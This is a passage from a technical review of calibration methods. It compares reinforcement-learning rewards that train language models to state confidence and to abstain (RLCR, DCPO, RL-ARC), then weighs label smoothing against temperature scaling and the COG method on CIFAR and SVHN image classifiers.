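Other safe rewards weight some thresholds more than others. Tan and colleagues found that rewards with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally made models less overconfident. But one hybrid of the Brier and log scores passed their theoretical test and still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

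Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, to make many questions hard to answer. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence. In a second experiment they used 15,000 maths problems.

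The table shows accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right, so using it is a form of post-hoc calibration.

| | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA: six new tasks | Trained on maths: maths | Trained on maths: five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7; 53 | 53.3; 40 | 56.1; 39 | 47.8; 45 |
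| RLVR | 63.0; 37 | 53.9; 46 | 72.9; 26 | 52.5; 49 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0; 7 | 53.9; 24 | 72.9; 10 | 52.5; 33 |
| RLCR | 62.1; 3 | 56.2; 21 | 72.7; 10 | 50.9; 25 |

RLCR had a much lower ECE than RLVR everywhere, with similar accuracy. The classifier achieved most of that improvement without changing the objective. On maths, it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On the new tasks after maths training, a version of the classifier that minimises squared error had an ECE of 27%, close to RLCR's 25%. RLCR's practical advantage is needing only one model.

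The average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had an ECE of 36% on HotpotQA, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it down. Yet this average ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69). A simple recalibration fitted on held-out questions might have removed much of the calibration error and would have taken even less compute, but the comparison doesn't include one.

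The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9%, while prompting the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%.

An ECE of 21% on new tasks is still large, and averages can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model looked well calibrated because it states 85 to 100% confidence on everything and every method was right about 90% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 36% to 23%, so the very low error in the main experiment doesn't hold for every model.

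### Does the calibration term cost accuracy?

Two other groups reran RLCR as a baseline for their own methods. Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, and Lee and Lee (2026) used several models in *RL-ARC*. Each cell again shows accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

| | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (Ma and colleagues) | 88.0; 10.5 | 90.2; 5.1 |
| AIME 2024 (Ma and colleagues) | 40.0; 51.5 | 32.8; 22.4 |
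| Programming, LiveCodeBench v5 (Ma and colleagues) | 32.0; 39.3 | 26.7; 23.1 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and Lee) | 56.9; 40 | 54.8; 22 |
| Maths, Llama-8B (Lee and Lee) | 59.5; 35 | 52.1; 29 |
| Six new tasks, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and Lee) | 47.6; 50 | 46.0; 20 |
| Six new tasks, Llama-8B (Lee and Lee) | 40.5; 53 | 42.1; 28 |

RLCR lowered ECE in every row, but it also lowered accuracy by seven points on AIME and on maths with the Llama model. Both groups were promoting alternatives to RLCR and may have tuned it less than their own methods.

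Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting gradients. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is positively related to correctness, the gradient direction that raises accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

The reward formula suggests another explanation. Under RLCR, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, compared with 1 more under a plain correctness reward. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so training rewards improvement less on answers the model already doubts. This fits the loss on AIME and the lack of one on the much easier MATH-500. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can offset part of the effect, but Damani and colleagues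 left that step out.

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, DCPO, gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the usual 1 or 0. The confidence tokens get

$$-\,\big|\,q - [\lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a]\,\big|$$

where ā is the share of correct answers among the eight sampled for that question. The average is important because an absolute error against single outcomes isn't a proper loss. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it would be lowest at a confidence of 1. Over the five sets of maths problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 12.8%, compared with 56.5% and 13.9% for RLCR. The gain is therefore mainly in accuracy.

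An earlier test by Damani and colleagues was less favourable to separation. They took a model already trained with RLVR and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, the same as RLCR's, but ECE was 8%, compared with 3% for RLCR. When they applied the Brier reward to the whole response, with no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to zero.

RLCR can also fail to change a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 437 steps, average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned their runs only lightly, so the result shows that the method needs care but doesn't rule out that it can work. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found RLCR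 overconfident, with most confidence scores at a handful of round numbers. RLCR had a lower ECE than the paper's new method on the kind of task used in training, but not on new tasks.

### Several answers, and confidence in the reasoning

A single answer with 40% confidence says nothing about the other 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a feverish patient who is coughing blood, one response lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. For K answers, the reward is the number that are correct minus their average Brier score:

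$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - a_i)^2$$

The table compares this with ordinary RLCR, which answers three times to produce a set of the same size.

| | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of the top answer (%) | ECE of the top answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, RLCR → several answers | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55 → 43 | 2 → 1 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17 → 19 | 13 → 31 |
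| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27 → 48 | 53 → 37 |

The sets contain more correct answers and take less text to produce, since the model reasons only once. But the top diagnosis was right less often, and calibration on HotpotQA got much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tend to add up to 1. On HotpotQA, the right answer was in the set less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower.

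Lee and Lee add a second number, the model's confidence c in its reasoning. Their reward, RL-ARC, subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases}\lambda_1\,(q-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\,c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, this lowered ECE on the six new tasks from 20% to 16% and raised accuracy from 46.0% to 47.3%, close to RLVR's 47.6%.

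The combined reward is no longer proper. With both weights at 1, the optimal confidence in an answer with an even chance of being correct is 0.4, not 0.5. This bias towards lower confidence could help on new tasks, where models are overconfident, much as label smoothing offsets overconfidence in image classifiers. It can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty on wrong answers alone lowered ECE to 15% while leaving the optimal answer confidence at p.

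These confidences are also less useful than the lower ECE suggests. On the new tasks, both RLCR and RL-ARC had an AUROC of 0.54, so their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores, 0.28 and 0.26, were slightly worse than the roughly 0.25 that would come from stating the model's average accuracy for every answer. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was higher, at 0.66 for RLCR and 0.69 for RL-ARC.

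Other 2026 proposals do not require the model to state its confidence as a number. *SanSi* subtracts the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer from the correctness reward, and shows that the expected gradient then follows the Brier score. In its experiments, this gave a lower ECE than supervised training with all three random seeds, at similar accuracy, so reinforcement learning need not harm calibration if the reward is well designed. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead rewards agreement between sampled answers when they are correct. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes a separate confidence output that can be trained directly with gradients.

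### Abstaining on unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer because they leave out a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. The main test of whether models abstain on such questions is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and others published in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes its 20 datasets, which range from school maths to patient interviews and mix answerable with unanswerable questions. That paper used a sample of 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that always abstains does badly.

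Models that reason at length often do worse on unanswerable questions. According to *EARS* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning models had a wider gap between their performance on answerable and unanswerable questions, and their reasoning was at least as long on the unanswerable ones.

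The problem extends to questions about images and documents. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three vision-language models almost never abstained under ordinary instructions. A strongly worded instruction to abstain helped a lot, which suggests the models had some usable signal of uncertainty. Their confidence was still miscalibrated, however.

Kalai and others suggest rewarding abstention directly, with a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Damani and colleagues tested a simpler version that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong one. When they made the trained model answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 31% on HotpotQA and 35% on new tasks, much worse than RLCR's.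 With a single-threshold reward, the model learns only whether its chance of success is above or below the threshold. It may also stop attempting hard questions that it might have learned to solve.

RLCR lets users choose a confidence threshold and reject, for example, any answer below 80%. This works only if the model's confidences are well calibrated on the user's own questions. Low confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that a question is unanswerable. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should respond to an unanswerable question with "not enough information" at 100% confidence or with a guess at near-zero confidence. The reward favours whichever response the answer key counts as correct, so teaching a model to recognise unanswerable questions requires including them in training and marking abstention as the right answer.

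## A worked comparison of label smoothing and temperature scaling

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) reports figures for accuracy, predicted probabilities and rejection side by side, which helps in choosing between label smoothing and temperature scaling for an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, its results favour ordinary cross-entropy with a correction after training. Label smoothing improves the probabilities on distorted images but makes anomalies much harder to reject, and a good correction after training seems to bring the same benefit without the harm.

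### Reading the CIFAR-10 results

Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 from scratch five times with cross-entropy and five times with label smoothing at a strength of 0.1. They then fitted a temperature for each cross-entropy network on held-out images. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the five runs of each method. The anomaly score is softmax confidence. All rows except the last are for distorted test images.

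| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.28 ± 0.59 | 74.22 ± 0.42 | 74.28 ± 0.59 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.03 ± 0.11 | 1.03 ± 0.02 | 1.19 ± 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| ECE (%) | 20.68 ± 0.56 | 11.39 ± 0.40 | 16.23 ± 0.65 |
| AUROC for anomalies (%) | 83.97 ± 2.70 | 72.17 ± 6.88 | 85.09 ± 2.43 |

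Label smoothing did not change accuracy under distribution shift. It halved the negative log-likelihood (NLL), but temperature scaling achieved 84% of that reduction without retraining. Smoothing also lowered the AUROC by almost 12 points, while temperature scaling did not lower it.

Under shift, smoothing has the better NLL, while the Brier scores are practically equal, even though both are proper losses. This is probably because NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. A network that exactly matches its smoothed labels gives 0.91 to its top class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, so its NLL on a mistake is at most 4.6. A network that gives 0.9999 to the wrong class and spreads the rest evenly has an NLL of 11.4. The Brier scores are about 1.8 in the first case and close to the maximum of 2 in the second, so avoiding extreme confidence in mistakes improves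 the Brier score much less.

Smoothing's ECE is also five points lower than temperature scaling's, but its Brier score is no better. This suggests that its refinement error is higher, which would fit Xia and colleagues' finding that smoothing worsens the ranking of right and wrong answers.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs of cross-entropy and smoothing is

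$$\sqrt{\frac{2.70^2 + 6.88^2}{5}} = 3.3$$

The gap of 11.8 points is therefore 3.6 standard errors. A t-test at the 5% level requires between 2.3 and 2.8, depending on how unequal the spreads are, so the harm to rejection is very probably real, though its size is uncertain. The smoothed networks also varied much more from run to run, so a single one could have an AUROC well above or below 72%.

The accuracies differ by 0.06 points, a fifth of a standard error. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.8 points in either direction, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Label smoothing's NLL is 0.16 lower than temperature scaling's, a difference of more than six standard errors. The Brier scores differ by only 0.01, too little to test with figures rounded to two decimals.

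This test doesn't suit the comparison between plain and temperature-scaled cross-entropy, because both rows describe the same five networks. The comparison requires the change in AUROC for each network, which the published averages don't give. Jordahn and Olmos (2024) used a similar setup in an earlier study, *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, and found that temperature scaling slightly lowered the AUROC on all three datasets, with one network each. It seems safest to treat temperature scaling as having little effect on rejection.

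### Does the verdict hold on other data?

Kalampalikis and colleagues repeated the comparison on house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-100, and with a second architecture, a WideResNet. Here are the AUROCs for anomalies, in percent:

| | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 94.78 ± 0.24 | 80.58 ± 1.66 | 95.33 ± 0.25 |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 93.26 ± 0.75 | 80.74 ± 1.00 | 93.81 ± 0.77 |
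| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.00 ± 1.36 | 67.88 ± 1.51 | 87.63 ± 1.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 71.92 ± 1.33 | 74.35 ± 2.98 | 73.23 ± 1.53 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 70.66 ± 2.85 | 75.69 ± 1.50 | 72.34 ± 2.92 |

The harm is even clearer on house numbers, where the ResNet's loss of 14 points is about 19 standard errors. On CIFAR-100, however, smoothing does best. With the ResNet, its lead is only 1.7 standard errors over plain cross-entropy and 0.7 over temperature scaling, so that result shows a lack of harm more than a benefit. With the WideResNet, it leads plain cross-entropy by 3.5 standard errors, but its lead over temperature scaling is just short of significant. The smoothed WideResNet was also four points more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so part of its gain may come from having learned the classes better.

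This reversal conflicts with *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which found that smoothing worsened anomaly detection at every strength tried, and more so at higher strengths. The paper explains the harm by comparing smoothing to a mild form of outlier exposure applied to the images the network should accept. That comparison doesn't explain why the result would differ with 100 classes.

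AUROC also doesn't show at which thresholds smoothing does harm. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the smoothed ResNet accepted 78.9% of the anomalies on CIFAR-10 and the plain one 76.4%, a difference within the noise. With the WideResNet on house numbers, smoothing reduced the share of accepted anomalies from 42.7% to 38.6%, although it also lowered AUROC by 12.5 points. The harm must therefore occur mostly at stricter thresholds, where the system answers only when its confidence is high. Smoothing matters less than the AUROC suggests for someone who plans to accept nearly everything. But no method in the comparison rejected even 30% of the CIFAR-10 anomalies at the 95% threshold with the ResNet, so none would be a useful filter there.

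Under shift, smoothing had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on both other datasets. On rotated house numbers, the ResNet's NLL was 2.19 with smoothing and 3.05 with temperature scaling, but the Brier scores were again nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, smoothing was better on both losses, with an NLL of 2.54 against 3.32 and a Brier score of 0.71 against 0.81. These results would be a good reason to prefer smoothing for problems like CIFAR-100, if the temperature scaling in this comparison worked as it should.

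### The temperatures look too low

There are signs that it didn't. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE only from 26.6% to 18.9%. Wang, Feng and Zhang reduced ECE to 1.4% on the same dataset, though with smaller networks. Jordahn and Olmos also had a surprisingly high error after scaling, 15.2%.

On ordinary images, temperature scaling divided the ResNet's NLL by about 1.7 on all three datasets: from 0.32 to 0.19 on house numbers, from 0.64 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.98 to 1.78 on CIFAR-100. It did the same on the shifted images. When a network is very overconfident, most of its loss comes from mistakes, and the loss on a confident mistake is roughly the gap between two logits, so dividing the logits by T divides the loss by roughly T. The fitted temperatures therefore seem to have been similar across the three datasets, although the CIFAR-100 networks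 were far more overconfident than the house-number networks and should have needed a much higher one. A plausible explanation is that the optimiser stopped near the starting temperature.

Kalampalikis and colleagues applied matrix scaling to the same cross-entropy networks, and the results support this suspicion. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, matrix scaling reached an NLL of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.36, both better than smoothing's 1.03 and 0.42. Its AUROC for anomalies was 86.9%, almost 15 points above smoothing's. It also matched or beat smoothing on house numbers. On these two datasets, smoothing has no advantage over the best simple correction of an ordinary network.

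On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 65.0% to 46.4%, probably because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 2,500 held-out images. The comparison did not include the penalised version of matrix scaling that did well in *CalArena*, so it has no post-hoc baseline on CIFAR-100 strong enough to judge label smoothing against.

### A slower last layer

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend neither smoothing nor temperature scaling but their own method, COG. Its simplest version treats the network's last layer as the calibrator and trains it more slowly than the rest:

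$$W \leftarrow W - \lambda_c \nabla_W L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_f \nabla_\theta L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

W stands for the last layer's weights, θ for all other weights, and L for ordinary cross-entropy. The last layer's learning rate λ_c was 20 times lower than the main rate λ_f on CIFAR-10 and 100 times lower on the other two datasets.

The idea comes from the Stackelberg game in game theory, in which a leader moves first and takes into account how a follower will respond. The calibrator is the leader, and the rest of the network is the follower. Solving this game would require working out how the whole network responds to each change in the last layer. COG skips that calculation and uses one loss, one set of training images and two learning rates, so it needs no more computation than ordinary training. Kalampalikis and colleagues acknowledge that COG's updates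 may not reach the game's solution.

COG builds on the two-stage method of Jordahn and Olmos, who trained a network as usual, froze its feature layers and trained new final layers on the same images. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, this cut ECE from 21.7% to 7.1% while accuracy hardly changed. COG is meant to achieve a similar effect in a single training run.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | COG |
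|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | 90.50 | 90.50 | 89.94 |
| NLL, ordinary images | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, distorted images (%) | 74.28 | 74.28 | 68.80 |
| NLL, distorted images | 2.03 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Brier score, distorted images | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| AUROC for anomalies (%) | 83.97 | 85.09 | 87.00 |

On ordinary images, COG matches temperature scaling's NLL without held-out calibration data but loses about half a point of accuracy. On distorted images it loses 5.5 points of accuracy, or nearly 14 standard errors, and its Brier score is worse than the uncorrected network's. The WideResNet shows the same pattern, with accuracy on distorted images falling from 74.2% to 67.4%. On CIFAR-100, COG makes the ResNet 5.4 points more accurate on ordinary images but 1.8 points less accurate on distorted ones.

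COG's results on anomaly detection are mixed. It beat temperature scaling on house numbers, 96.6% to 95.3%, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is within the noise, and on CIFAR-100 it scored more than three points below plain cross-entropy.

The learning-rate schedule may explain some of this. The COG runs cut the learning rate tenfold every ten epochs, so after 30 epochs the rate was a thousandth of its initial value. The plain networks apparently kept a constant rate of 0.0001 for up to 300 epochs. The COG networks may therefore be well calibrated partly because they in effect stopped training early, and perhaps this also explains part of their weakness on distorted images. Training a plain network on COG's schedule, with one rate for all layers, would separate the effect of the schedule from that of COG itself.

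Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained COG with smoothed labels, which provides a second test of label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered COG's NLL on distorted images from 1.57 to 1.11, left accuracy on those images about the same, and lowered the AUROC for anomalies from 87.0% to 81.9%. These are the same three effects as before, though the harm to rejection is smaller.

### Runs that would settle the open points

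Some of the doubts need no new training, only the saved networks:

- To check the temperatures, one could try a grid of values, keep the one with the lowest validation loss, and do this for the smoothed networks as well as the plain ones. If scaled cross-entropy then reaches an NLL of 1.03 on distorted CIFAR-10 images, smoothing's lead over temperature scaling there is gone.
- The harm to rejection may depend on the anomaly score. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that smoothing draws images of the same class closer together inside the network, and reports that a nearest-neighbour score works better as a result. Running that score on both sets of networks would show whether smoothing damages the features or only the softmax confidence.
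- The AUROCs may combine very different anomalies. In the setup of Jordahn and Olmos, which this comparison follows, the anomalies for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 photos and house numbers. Separate figures for each would show whether smoothing hurts with near anomalies, far ones or both.
- None of these figures measure how well the networks reject their own mistakes. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) would, and it needs only the stored predictions.

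*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps smoothing out of the confidence scores by using smoothed labels only while the network learns its features, then freezing the features and training a classifier on ordinary labels. It smooths more strongly for images that already stand out from other classes, and reports gains of up to 4.7% in rejecting unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones. Those gains are over the same methods with a fixed smoothing strength, so showing that smoothing itself helps would require a run without it.

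Resolving the other doubts would require retraining the models. The plain networks were weak: the ResNet-101 reached 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on CIFAR-100, while Genç and colleagues got 95.0% and 77.1% from a much smaller ResNet-18. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They searched for COG's learning rates but used one fixed rate for the plain networks and one fixed smoothing strength. They ran the two-stage method with its default settings, and it reached only 52.7% on CIFAR-100. A fairer comparison would use the same number of tuning trials for cross-entropy and smoothing, choose the settings by validation loss after calibration, and start from a training recipe that reaches normal accuracy. If smoothing still leads on CIFAR-100 under those conditions, the reversal is probably real.

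All these images are also only 32 pixels wide, and the usual anomaly score, softmax confidence, may behave differently on larger ones. *VOLTA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that softmax confidence scales poorly to large, difficult datasets and that the highest logit consistently does better. Smoothing changes that logit unevenly, so switching to it might not avoid the harm. Xia and colleagues have published their most important models, and their ImageNet networks differ only in smoothing strength. They left the effect on anomaly detection to future work, so an easy next test would be to score those networks on a standard set of anomalies.
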